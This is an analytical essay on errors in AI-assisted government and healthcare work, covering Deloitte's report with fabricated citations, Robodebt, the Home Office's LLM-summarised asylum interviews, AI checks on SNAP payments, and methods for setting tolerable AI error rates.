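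On an earlier version of its web page, the department described the changes as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes" (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, 2025). That description left out the rewritten court case. The department replaced the report again on 3 February 2026 to make further corrections, according to the current page, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). By December 2025, the government was also reviewing Deloitte's place on its list of approved suppliers, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

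### Whether the findings survive

Deloitte consistently said that the errors did not affect its findings or recommendations, and the department kept all the recommendations. But Rudge told the *Australian Financial Review* that nobody could trust them because "the core analysis was done by an AI" and Deloitte had not at first disclosed this.

Rudge was responding to the disclosure in the corrected report. The letters released later show that the AI work on the citations was separate from the AI work on the code. If Deloitte's account is accurate, the invented books are not direct evidence of mistakes in the code analysis, though they don't show that it was right either.

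Deloitte's corrections suggest that many of the references had little to do with its conclusions. If a claim stays the same when its source is replaced, it probably wasn't based on that source. In its first list of corrections, Deloitte replaced all six footnotes to Crawford's non-existent book with one real chapter she had written with two colleagues. The original footnotes had pointed to six different passages, and one chapter is unlikely to support six separate points equally well.

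That supports Deloitte's position, but it is an embarrassing defence because it means the references were there mainly to make the report look well researched. Rudge said that Deloitte had used his colleagues' work as "tokens of legitimacy", cited but not read. References added after the conclusions can't have changed them, but they can make a minister more confident in those conclusions than the evidence justifies.

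Other parts of the report did depend on outside sources. To judge the damage, a reader has to check how much support each claim would have without its reference.

| Claim or topic in the report | Main support | Effect of removing a false reference |
|---|---|---|
| Defects in the system affected 1,326 people | The department's own investigations | None |
| Most of the system's rules are not fully traceable to law or policy and the code | A comparison of 368 rules with the code | None, but mistakes in the comparison would matter |
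| What the court decided in the Amato case | The court's orders | The claim becomes narrower |
| How other countries run welfare | Published research | The department could not find the article on Sweden |

The comparison of rules is the most important item in the table. Deloitte judged that 83 of the 368 rules (23%) were fully met, meaning each had a clear basis in law or policy and the code implemented it with few gaps. It rated 192 as partially met and 62 as not met, and found no evidence either way for 31. Deloitte described the comparison as manual and admitted it was partly subjective. But it listed the AI tool among its methods for assessing whether the code matched the requirements, so it isn't clear how much the ratings relied on AI.

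Even a fairly high error rate would not change the finding that most rules were not fully met. If a quarter of the 285 lower ratings were wrong and those rules were fully met, the number of fully met rules would rise from 83 to 154, which is still only 42% of the total. Deloitte would have to be wrong about more than a third of the 285 before most rules were fully met. Individual ratings are less certain, so anyone who wants to change a particular rule should recheck its rating first.

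The court case shows how a false reference can mislead even when the general point is sound. The corrected report quotes the judge as writing that there was no material capable of supporting Amato's debt and that the decision was therefore irrational in law. The invented quotation went further and stated a general rule about the burden of proof and about reducing anyone's entitlements. An official could have cited it as a judge's ruling in a dispute over different benefits. But the Amato case concerned Robodebt, so Deloitte's findings about the newer system did not depend on it.

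One disputed source was a real article by the legal scholar Terry Carney, cited under the wrong title. The report used it to support a recommendation to plan the system's development better, including by building it from flexible modules. The journalist pointed out that the article argues against excessive conditions on benefits. Deloitte replied that modules would make it easier to treat people individually and that the conflict was "largely academic". Treating people individually may be a good reason to use modules, but it doesn't show that Carney's research supports the recommendation, and checking that the article exists would not have caught this problem.

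Some claims depend entirely on their source. Deloitte compared the system's record with human error rates of 5% to 6.5% in manual data processing, which it took from research on spreadsheets. Department staff confirmed that this research exists. If an AI had invented it, the comparison would have had no basis, but the sentence would have looked the same.

The strongest reason to accept the main findings is that other evidence agrees with them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, separately found that agencies had unlawfully cancelled benefits under the same system, as Austaxpolicy reports. In their press release *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*, the Australian Greens condemned Deloitte's conduct but still relied on the substance of its review.

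Rudge was still right to distrust a report with invented sources, because they suggest that people prepared the rest carelessly too. If one report in ten is careless, and 40% of careless reports contain an invented source compared with 1% of careful ones, then among 1,000 reports, 40 careless ones and nine careful ones would contain an invented source. Finding an invented source would therefore raise the chance that a report is careless from 10% to about 82%. These numbers are only illustrative, but the chance rises steeply whenever invented sources are much rarer in careful work.

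A careless report can still be correct, so it makes sense to recheck the rest of it. Deloitte did this under its own chief risk officer. An independent check would have been more convincing, especially since Deloitte had already announced its conclusion.

False references can also harm people when the findings are true. The Australian Council of Social Service used the review to urge the employment minister to stop the penalties, according to its press release. An invented book gives anyone who wants to keep the penalties an easy reason to dismiss the review. If that delayed a justified reform, people on benefits would face the penalties for longer.

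### Other government reports

The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid about C$1.6 million for a second Deloitte report, on its health workforce, which cited fake studies under the names of real researchers (Fortune, 2025). The Independent, a local news outlet, investigated the report, and its reporter later found internal emails showing that Deloitte had helped write the government's response to that investigation (Brake, 2026, *Watchdog says it can't investigate Deloitte over use of AI*).

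In Australia, an official had refused to approve Deloitte's account of its own errors, but in Newfoundland and Labrador the contractor helped the government answer questions about the contractor's work. When a government relies on a contractor in this way, the public has little independent reason to believe the report's conclusions, even if they are sound. False studies could also do more damage in a workforce report than in the Australian review. If an estimate of how many nurses a bonus would retain comes from a study that doesn't exist, the government has no basis for deciding how large the bonus should be.

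Another Australian case involved a law that affects far more people, the ban on social media for children under 16. In August 2025, the government released a report in support of the ban, on a A$3.48 million trial of technology for checking people's ages online. According to Týden.cz's *Ve zprávě k australskému zákazu sítí pro děti jsou vymyšlené citace* (2026), *The Guardian* found six faulty citations in the report's section on emerging technologies, after a submission to a Senate inquiry had pointed out at least two. Some of the citations' identification numbers led to no article, or to a different one.

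These citations can't have influenced the vote on the ban, because Parliament had already passed it in November 2024. They probably did little damage to the report's main results either, since most of it describes first-hand testing. But the Senate inquiry was considering how to enforce the ban more strongly, and anyone choosing a newer method of checking ages would need reliable research on that method.

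It isn't certain that AI caused these errors. The Age Check Certification Scheme, the British organisation that ran the trial, first denied using AI. It later said it had used ChatGPT to rework and shorten some paragraphs but not to produce citations, and that it had checked every reference. People also make mistakes in identification numbers, so a wrong number is weaker evidence of AI use than a citation to a book that never existed.

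In October 2026, Western Australia asked Deloitte for a refund because its AI-aided report on universities contained fake references and incorrect calculations (Stanciuc, 2026, *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*). The incorrect calculations are potentially more serious. A government can remove a false reference and keep the conclusion, but if a total is wrong, the option that looked cheapest may not be. This was at least the second time an Australian government had sought a refund from Deloitte for such a report, so the publicity about an earlier case in 2025 did not prevent a repeat.

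### The cases nobody has found

These are only the cases that someone caught, so we can't tell from them how often AI puts false evidence into government documents. Suppose governments publish 1,000 AI-assisted reports and outsiders expose five with invented sources. The true rate is 1% if those five are half of the reports with invented sources, but 25% if they are one in fifty. To estimate the true rate, somebody would have to pick reports at random and check their sources.

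The known cases also overrepresent fabricated sources, because these are the easiest errors to prove. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) takes its title from this kind of error and collects five episodes in which AI errors embarrassed governments. It is much harder to prove that a report misrepresents a real study, as the dispute over Carney's article shows.

Rudge could find the invented book only because the department published the report. Officials also write briefings and cost estimates that only a minister and a few advisers will see. If AI invents a source in one of those, no outside expert will see it, so only the officials' own checks could catch it.

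## Errors in benefit and asylum decisions made at scale

When a benefits agency builds a wrong rule into its software, everyone whose circumstances fit the rule gets the wrong result, whereas a false reference in a report misleads only the people who rely on that report. Suppose caseworkers make unrelated mistakes in 1,000 of 100,000 cases. Some people lose money, others gain, and those who lose have little in common. If one faulty rule causes the 1,000 errors instead, they may all go against seasonal workers, and a second official who applies the same rule will confirm every error.

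When many errors share a cause, an agency that finds it can correct all the cases together. But agencies often rely on appeals to find the cause, and many people never appeal.

### How Robodebt created debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which produced the debt that Deanna Amato challenged in court, used automated averaging, not AI. The government compared the income people had reported while on benefits with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed, it asked the person to explain. According to the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme, as quoted by Self-Employed Australia, if the person didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or agreed with the tax figure, the government spread the employer's total evenly over a period, often the employment dates the employer had given. Wherever the average was more than the person could earn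 without losing benefit, the government raised a debt.

In a hypothetical case, a casual worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, then has no work and claims benefits from January to June. The Australian tax year starts in July, so all 26 fortnights fall in one tax year. The benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150. The employer has reported the whole year as the period of employment.

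| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit paid, correctly | A$0 | A$550 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | No claim | A$125 |
| False overpayment | A$0 | A$425 |

Over 13 fortnights, the false overpayment totals A$5,525, although the worker reported everything correctly and owes nothing. Someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year and received A$125 in benefit would have no debt, because their average matches their real earnings.

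The errors therefore fell mainly on people with uneven incomes. In Austaxpolicy's summary of his report for the Commission, the social policy researcher Peter Whiteford singles out students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* says Whiteford had warned about averaging in 2017, and recalled thinking at the time that "they can't possibly have done that".

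### Who had to prove the debt

Officials had used averaging before Robodebt, but BTW Media points out that the scheme changed the scale of the practice and made recipients find the evidence. They had to enter old pay details online or get records from former employers. If they didn't, the system could use the average instead.

This changed what happened when people didn't respond. Suppose 1,000 people who owe nothing get a letter, and 400 of them don't respond because they have moved, have lost their payslips or don't understand the letter. If the agency has to prove each debt, an official must look for evidence in those 400 cases and will find none. If the recipients have to disprove it, the agency records all 400 as owing money.

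At the scheme's peak in 2017, the government sent 20,000 debt notices a week without explaining how it had calculated the debts, according to Australian Greens' *Robodebt*. *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the Royal Commission, estimated that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. Some of these people may have been overpaid, but their averaged income couldn't establish whether they were.

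According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government stopped relying on income averaging alone in November 2019, and in 2020 it reduced to zero every debt based even partly on averaging. The Commission's 2023 report found that the scheme had produced inaccurate results and broken the law on calculating income, as summarised in APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024). The scheme was supposed to save A$1.5 billion but had a net cost of A$565 million, according to Commission figures cited by the Greens. The Commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

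### Appeals that corrected one case at a time

Some people challenged their debts and won. The first tier of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled against averaging in many cases, but the scheme continued, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

Suppose a rule creates 10,000 false debts, 3% of the people appeal, and all of them win. If the agency cancels only those debts, 9,700 remain. If someone reads the first 20 rulings and notices that the tribunal rejected the same calculation each time, the agency can cancel all 10,000. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended this kind of reading, with a system for bringing significant tribunal cases to senior officials' attention and public access to important first-tier rulings. It also recommended that agencies disclose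 the rules behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them. The experts could then find a fault without waiting for an appeal.

Adding staff to an automated process may not be enough to prevent widespread errors. In 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using software called MiDAS to identify fraud. Robert Charette reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018 that a state review had found errors in 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings made by the software alone and 44% of the 22,589 made with some staff involvement. Even with staff involved, the agency falsely accused nearly 10,000 people. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so their involvement doesn't necessarily explain the whole difference in error rates.

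### AI summaries of asylum interviews

The UK Home Office now uses an LLM in asylum decisions, which can matter even more than a benefit payment. The tool summarises transcripts of interviews with claimants, which can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a two-phase pilot between May and October 2024, with 60 caseworkers using the tool in the first phase and 45 in the second.

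Technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker saw it. They removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. Caseworkers with summaries took 23 minutes less on average to review transcripts, a 32% reduction, which implies a fall from about 72 minutes to 49. A check on a sample of decisions found similar quality with and without the tool.

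That result is reassuring about the tool when specialists have already removed the summaries they know are bad. It can't show what caseworkers do with a bad summary, because the specialists had tried to keep those from reaching them. The pilot was also too small to test whether outcomes changed for every group of claimants, and the evaluation recommended a fuller test after deployment.

The Home Office made the tool operational on 27 April 2026. A week earlier, it was still giving Parliament the pilot's error rate of 9% (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*). Asked how the department would keep flawed summaries from caseworkers, the minister Alex Norris replied that the tool can't decide a claim and that caseworkers must read all the evidence (Norris, *Asylum*, 2026). He did not say whether specialists would read each summary first, as they had in the pilot.

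### A higher failure rate after the rollout

Between April and July 2026, Home Office experts checked 203 summaries from live use. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that 22% failed a first assessment and 30 of the 56 examined at a second stage failed too. The figures come from an investigation by the Open Rights Group, which campaigns against AI in immigration decisions, but the Home Office did the assessments itself.

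It isn't clear how the two stages fit together. If the second stage rechecked summaries that looked doubtful in the first, the confirmed failure rate is 30 of 203, or 15%. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that 45 summaries failed the first assessment, 139 passed and the results for the other 19 are unexplained. A poor score for relevance could not by itself fail a summary, so the failed summaries probably had problems besides irrelevant material. The experts may still have applied a stricter standard than the specialists in the pilot, and a change of standard alone can multiply a measured error rate, as it did for AI-written clinical notes.

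The Open Rights Group objects that 203 summaries are only about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases. That estimate may be high, since the whole queue for a first decision had fallen below 50,000 by November 2025. The share also matters less than it seems to, because a random sample of 203 puts the first-stage failure rate between about 17% and 28% however many cases there are. The more serious problem is that sampling measures errors but doesn't correct them. In the pilot, a specialist stopped each flawed summary they found, but now about 1,500 to 2,200 flawed summaries in every 10,000 may reach a caseworker who has to notice the fault alone.

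A sample this small can also miss errors that are concentrated in one group. Suppose 5% of claimants disclose torture late in the interview, and the tool leaves the disclosure out of the summary half the time. Only 2.5% of all summaries would have this fault. A sample of 203 would include about ten such claimants and five faulty summaries, which could easily look like unrelated mistakes.

The claimant would spot such an omission at once, but Illingworth notes that claimants can't see the summary of their interview, though they may correct the interview record. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reports that the Home Office also doesn't tell claimants when it has used AI to summarise their case. By contrast, the Australian kidney patient whose record wrongly mentioned psychedelic mushrooms could read her doctor's letter.

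Lawyers commissioned by a campaign group, the Open Rights Group, concluded in March 2026 that the Home Office's use of the tools was probably unlawful, partly because claimants may be unable to correct inaccurate summaries of their personal data. A court might disagree. The immigration inspector has asked the group for more information while choosing topics for next year's inspections, and the Home Office says it will publish updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

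### The caseworkers and the appeals behind them

Human decisions were often poor before the summary tool was introduced. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) gives Home Office quality scores for 3,040 decisions in the year to October 2025. About 6% received the lowest score, which usually means the outcome was probably wrong. Another 40% contained significant or critical errors, although the outcome was probably right. An accurate summary could help caseworkers notice details they would otherwise miss in a long file.

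But the same inspection gives reasons to doubt that caseworkers will catch the tool's mistakes. Their turnover rate was 42% in the year to May 2025, and they typically left after about 11 months. Of the 252 who answered the inspectors' survey, 84% said senior managers prioritised quantity, and 86% disagreed that their targets were set at the right level. A caseworker who is behind on a target has a strong reason to rely on the summary and skim the transcript.

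Inspectors also found evidence that staff had inappropriately used Copilot and ChatGPT, which nobody had approved for the work, in interviews and decision letters. Managers said they had dealt with these cases. A sample of the official tool's summaries would not include any text from Copilot or ChatGPT.

Appeals are the next check, but they took nearly 50 weeks on average in April 2025, according to the Electronic Immigration Network. At that speed, the first refusals based on the new summaries would reach a judge in about spring 2027, after the tool had summarised tens of thousands of interviews. Claimants who don't know that a summary existed can't argue that it was wrong, though they can still win on the evidence.

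Appeals also catch only wrongful refusals, because people who are granted asylum do not appeal. In a single small exercise in 2025, Home Office staff examined 47 grants and found that 37 lacked enough evidence for a decision and were therefore likely to be incorrect.

The Home Office learned little even from successful appeals. In 2024, a unit that reviews some cases before they reach a tribunal withdrew a number of refusals, 74% of them because the decision was wrong or partly flawed. But after the department changed its case database, it could not send appeal outcomes back to the offices that had made the decisions. It expected to fix this by the end of 2025. The problem was different in Australia, where the government had tribunal rulings but failed to act on them.

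### AI checks on food-assistance payments

AI can also look for mistakes people have already made. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income households in the US buy food. Its payment error rate is overpayments plus underpayments, as a share of all benefits. From October 2027, a state with an error rate of 6% or more will have to pay at least 5% of its benefit costs. In some states, that payment could exceed a billion dollars a year.

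*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) used federal audit data for 2024 to simulate three ways of checking cases before the first payment. In the first, a statistical model picks out risky cases and staff search them for mistakes. In the second, an LLM reads every file and flags specific discrepancies, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip, for an experienced reviewer to check. The third combines the two methods. Of the 48 states in the study and the District of Columbia, 27 had payment error rates of 6% or more before the simulated checks.

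| Method | Brought below 6%, out of 27 |
|---|---|
| Risk scores alone | 25 |
| AI flags alone | 19 |
| Both | 26 |

In the 25 places where risk scores alone were enough, using them typically took about seven times as much staff time as the combined method. With either method, the reviews generally cost far less than the smallest penalty a state would face.

The simulation assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors visible in a file, that 80% of its flags are right, and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they check. Nobody has shown that an LLM can find these errors so reliably. Under these assumptions, staff who check every flag correct 64% of the visible errors (80% of 80%). The AI can't flag income from a job the applicant never mentioned, which is why AI flags alone didn't bring Massachusetts below 6%.

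Flags save time mostly because reviewers know where to look. A flag takes five minutes to check, so 100 flags take 500 minutes and lead to 64 corrections, or about eight minutes each. An ordinary search of one part of a case takes ten minutes and finds an error half the time when there is one. If one search in ten covers a part with an error, each correction takes an average of 200 minutes.

Chohlas-Wood varied most of the assumptions. If the AI flags only 60% of visible errors, the combined method still brings 25 places below 6%. If ordinary searches succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%, using risk scores alone takes 2.8 times as long as the combined method, instead of seven times. But the simulation did not separately vary the share of flags that are right, and false alarms were a serious problem when researchers had software look up medical claims. If only 20% of flags were right, each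 correction would take about 31 minutes, still much less than 200, but reviewers who dismiss four flags out of five may start dismissing correct ones.

The simulation also treats a false flag as five wasted minutes. A real reviewer might accept the flag and cut a correct payment, or ask a family for more documents while they wait for food. Chohlas-Wood recommends measuring such delays in practice. The audit data cover only households that received benefits, so they can't be used to tell whether the checks would reduce wrongful refusals.

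Even so, this design is much safer than Robodebt's. If the AI misses an error, the household gets the payment it would have got anyway. If the AI flags one, an official has to confirm it before the payment changes, and the household doesn't have to prove anything unless the official asks.

### When a human signature is a real check

Governments often respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring a person to make or approve each one. Ben Green, a public policy researcher, examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies expect of them, partly because of automation bias. He also argues that the requirement makes faulty software look safe, so agencies can adopt it without fixing it, and blame can fall on the official who approved the decision. He proposes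 that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm suits the task and that the planned oversight works. The public should then be able to review that evidence.

One reply is that oversight can work under the right conditions. Sarah Sterz and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that overseers need the power to change outcomes, access to the relevant facts, control over their own conduct and suitable intentions. The Michigan case gives some support to both positions. Findings with staff involvement were wrong about half as often as those the software made alone, but still far too often.

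A stronger objection to Green's proposal is that waiting for proof can also harm people. Asylum decisions made without AI summaries are often poor, and a tired caseworker can underpay a family while an AI check that might catch the mistake is still being evaluated. An agency could reasonably start with a small trial in which specialists screen every output, as the Home Office did. Removing that screening at rollout is much harder to justify if the agency hasn't first found out whether caseworkers can do it themselves.

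Asylum caseworkers can disregard a summary and have the transcript, but they may lack time and an easy way to compare the two. The pilot's designers left out references to the transcript to keep the tool simple, so the summaries did not show where each fact came from. Some caseworkers said this limited the time they saved. Adding references would make false statements quicker to check, though it wouldn't reveal facts the summary left out.

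The Home Office could test how well its caseworkers catch errors in the summaries, without putting any claimant at risk. The specialists in the pilot identified a set of flawed summaries. Caseworkers who hadn't seen those cases could decide them again as an exercise. Half would receive the flawed summary and the full transcript, and half would receive only the transcript. If both groups reached similar decisions, that would be good evidence that reading the transcript makes up for errors in the summary.

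## How to set a tolerable error rate

An exercise like this would give the Home Office a miss rate, but the department would still have to decide how many errors it can accept. Safety engineers usually work backwards from the harm. They set a limit on it, work out how a fault leads to it, and calculate how often the fault can occur without exceeding that limit. The method also suits AI outputs if someone can estimate what happens to an error after the software makes it.

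### From a limit on harm to an error rate

Suppose a hospital group plans to use an LLM to draft 100,000 discharge summaries a year. It first defines the harm precisely, for example as an injury from a mistake in the medication list. It then sets a limit, such as five injuries a year, and estimates a rate for each step from mistake to injury: the LLM makes an error, the error is serious, the doctor signs the summary without correcting it, and the patient comes to harm before anyone else notices.

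| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| H | Injuries allowed per year | 5 |
| N | Summaries per year | 100,000 |
| s | Share of errors that are serious | 10% |
| m | Miss rate, the share of serious errors that doctors fail to correct | 40% |
| g | Chance that a missed serious error injures the patient | 5% |

If a share p of the summaries contain an error, the expected number of injuries a year is N × p × s × m × g. Setting that equal to H and solving for p gives the highest tolerable error rate:

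p_max = H / (N × s × m × g)

In the example, N × s × m × g is 200, so p_max is 5 / 200, or 2.5%. If doctors miss 80% of serious errors instead of 40%, p_max falls to 1.25%. The same software could therefore be tolerable on a quiet ward but not on a busy one.

The estimates must use consistent definitions. If p is the share of summaries with an error, s must be the share of those summaries in which the error is serious. Taking p and s from studies that count errors differently can make the answer several times too high or too low. The miss rate, m, should be measured on serious errors, because reviewers catch some kinds of error far more often than others. If two people check each summary, m is the share of these errors that both miss. That share is larger than the product of their separate miss rates when they tend to miss the same errors.

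The formula also works for government decisions. Suppose an asylum department summarises 30,000 interviews a year and will accept at most ten wrongful refusals a year from faulty summaries. If 20% of the faulty summaries have a serious fault, caseworkers miss half of those, and one in ten of the missed faults leads to a wrongful refusal, p_max is about 3.3%. At the 9% failure rate from the Home Office pilot, the department should expect 27 wrongful refusals a year. Apart from the 9%, these inputs are invented, and the Home Office would have to measure its own.

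Sometimes no available tool is accurate enough. Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) studied 774 AI cases in *AI Mismatches* and argue that many harms arise because a task needs better performance than developers can realistically achieve. They point out that moderately accurate speech recognition is good enough for voicemail but not for a court transcript. A hospital that can't find an accurate enough tool can still change the other terms. If a pharmacist's check of every medication list halves m, p_max doubles. Using the tool only for patients who take few drugs would reduce N and probably s.

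### How much harm to allow

The harm that happens without AI is an obvious reference point. If mistakes in handwritten summaries injure eight patients a year, limiting the tool to eight injuries a year allows an error rate of 4%. If the tool must halve the harm, the limit is four injuries and the allowable error rate is 2%.

Many people want AI to do better than the staff it assists. For *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026) sent a questionnaire to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 members of the public in Sweden. Respondents read how well people currently perform three tasks and stated how many cases an AI system should be allowed to miss or refer unnecessarily. In one task, a nurse decides which patients with chest pain need a referral.

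| | Nurse | AI, physicians' standard | AI, public's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred, per 100 emergencies | 84 | 95 | 100 |
| Referred, per 100 patients who don't need it | 66 | 50 | 50 |

The public's standard allows no missed emergencies. A limit of zero injuries makes p_max zero, which no tool or nurse can achieve while still sending some patients home. Rasmus Arvidsson, one of the researchers, pointed out that an AI system could avoid every miss by declaring all patients ill, but would then be useless. The University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*, which quotes him, also notes that the results may not fully represent the population, because only 45% of the physicians and 31% of the public replied.

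A tool that referred 90 of the 100 emergencies and 50 of the patients who didn't need a referral would fail both standards, yet it would miss six fewer emergencies than the nurse. The survey shows what people want from AI, but not whether they would prefer the nurse to a tool that falls short of that.

Medical professionals have given mixed answers about how much AI error they would tolerate. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, 44 staff at a Danish radiology department would accept, on average, an error rate of 6.8% from AI and 11.3% from people reading knee X-rays. In *Artificial intelligence adoption in French cardiovascular care*, 48% of cardiologists would accept AI that performed about as well as the average clinician. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, 30.3% of Australian dermatologists wanted AI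 to match the error rate of the best dermatologist.

Hospitals have good reason to ask for more than equal performance, because doctors make different mistakes, while one faulty software update can affect every patient in a hospital group on the same day. A tool with a 1% chance each year of injuring 500 people, and no other risk, injures five a year on average and so meets the limit, but most hospitals would still want to avoid it. They can set a second limit on the harm from any single failure, and meet it by trying each update on one ward first.

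*Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* points out that developers largely set the performance targets. They are poorly placed to do so alone, because a tolerable error rate depends on how many patients a hospital has and how well its staff check the output.

### Tracing the path from error to injury

Engineers have two established ways to find the steps between a fault and an injury. One, the fault tree, starts with the injury and works backwards. In the case of the stopped drug, the patient is harmed only if the summary lists the drug, the doctor misses the mistake and the pharmacist doesn't query it. The summary can be wrong either because the LLM misread a note or because the note itself was wrong. When every event has to happen, analysts multiply the probabilities, provided the events are independent. When any one event is enough, they add the probabilities, provided the events are rare.

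The tolerance formula is a fault tree with a single branch. Drawing the whole tree may reveal other branches, such as a summary that leaves out a drug the patient still needs. The limit of five injuries then applies to the total across all branches.

In failure mode and effects analysis, a team lists the ways each step could fail and scores each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, often from 1 to 10. It then multiplies the scores to decide what to fix first. The list is useful, but the product can mislead. A fatal overdose scored 10, 2 and 3 gets 60 points, and so does a duplicated paragraph scored 3, 4 and 5. A hospital is better off using the scores to find the serious failures, then estimating how often those actually happen.

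Medical-device rules already require much of this work. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, requires manufacturers to identify hazards, estimate and control the risks, and keep collecting information after the device is in use. It lets manufacturers set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

England adds two mandatory standards for health software, DCB0129 for developers and DCB0160 for the hospitals and other organisations that use their products. Developers must appoint a clinical safety officer, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. They also need a risk management plan, a hazard log and a report making the case that the product is safe, according to its *Clinical Safety*. NHS England advises developers that complying with ISO 14971 does not exempt them from DCB0129.

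A separate standard for users makes sense because a developer can measure p but usually can't measure m or g, which depend on how much time a hospital's doctors have and what its pharmacists check. A hospital that copies the developer's risk assessment into its own therefore leaves out m and g, which only the hospital can assess.

Both NHS standards date from 2009, and their current versions from 2018. Patient Safety Learning's *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap* (2025) objects that they were written for predictable software with fixed logic. An LLM can summarise the same notes differently each time, so passing a test once is weaker evidence than it would be for a dose calculator. Experts cited in BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* say that no one routinely monitors or enforces compliance. NHS England's consultation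 on revising the standards closed in September 2026. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) reports that the government has since accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare.

### A model of nurses who follow AI advice

The miss rate is hard to estimate because it depends on how people behave. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, tried to predict it from the accuracy of the AI, the nurse's experience and the complexity of the task. In the main model, a nurse makes an error only by following wrong advice:

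error = R × (1 − A)

Here R is reliance, the probability that the nurse follows the AI, and A is the AI's accuracy. Reliance rises with the AI's accuracy and the task's complexity, and falls with the nurse's experience. The model predicts that a novice doing a complex task with an AI that is 90% accurate will follow it 93.8% of the time, which gives an error rate of 0.938 × 0.1, or 9.4%. At 70% accuracy, the error rate is 26.5%.

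To keep novices' errors on complex tasks below 10%, the AI must be at least 89.4% accurate. For experienced nurses doing simple tasks, 80.6% is enough because they follow the AI less often. Modelling human behaviour makes little difference to the figure for novices, since a novice who followed the AI every time would need it to be 90% accurate, only 0.6 percentage points more.

The main model also assumes that nurses never make mistakes when they ignore the AI. Tajima drops this assumption in a joint version, where p_c is the nurse's accuracy when deciding alone:

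error = R(1 − A) + (1 − R)(1 − p_c)

Suppose a novice is right 60% of the time when working alone, and follows the advice of a 90%-accurate AI in 94% of decisions. Following wrong advice causes errors in 0.94 × 0.1 = 9.4% of decisions, and the novice's own judgement causes errors in another 0.06 × 0.4 = 2.4%. The total error rate is 11.8%. To keep it below 10%, the AI would have to be about 92% accurate.

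Even a perfect AI may not reduce errors to a tolerable rate when experienced nurses use it for simple tasks, because the model predicts that they would follow it only 57% of the time. If they are right 80% of the time on their own, they would still make errors in 20% of the 43% of decisions where they don't follow the AI, or 8.6% of all decisions. If they are right 70% of the time or less, no AI can bring their error rate below 10%.

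It is more useful to compare the joint error with the nurse's unaided error rate, 1 − p_c. The difference is R × (p_c − A), which is negative whenever the AI is more accurate than the nurse. With a 70%-accurate AI, the novice who is right 60% of the time alone would make errors in about 31% of complex decisions instead of 40%. A hospital that required 89.4% accuracy would reject this tool even though it reduces errors.

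The nurses in these examples are hypothetical. Tajima estimated the link between accuracy and reliance from three experiments in which 3,502 laypeople, helped by software, predicted whether speed daters would want to see each other again. Tajima assumed the effects of experience and complexity, drawing on earlier research. The experiments mostly measured reliance as agreement with the software, so someone who would have made the same prediction anyway counted as relying on it. Tajima therefore describes the thresholds as illustrative and more useful for comparing users and tasks than as exact targets.

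A more serious problem is that the main model assumes people follow right and wrong advice equally often. The physicians in the dermatology experiment kept most of their correct answers when the LLM was wrong, so people can tell the difference to some extent. If a nurse follows 97% of the right advice and 67% of the wrong advice from a 90%-accurate AI, overall reliance is 94%, but only 6.7% of decisions go wrong because of the AI, compared with 9.4% if the nurse followed all advice at the same 94% rate.

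In another version of the model, nurses correct half of the wrong advice they would otherwise have followed, which lowers the accuracy needed to keep novices' errors on complex tasks below 20% from about 78% to 52%. Reliance on wrong advice in this model corresponds to m in the tolerance formula. A hospital should measure it directly, because the number of errors can change a great deal while overall reliance stays the same.

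### The weakest assumption

The 2.5% answer in the discharge example is less exact than it looks. If s, m and g could each be half or double the estimate, p_max could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 20%.

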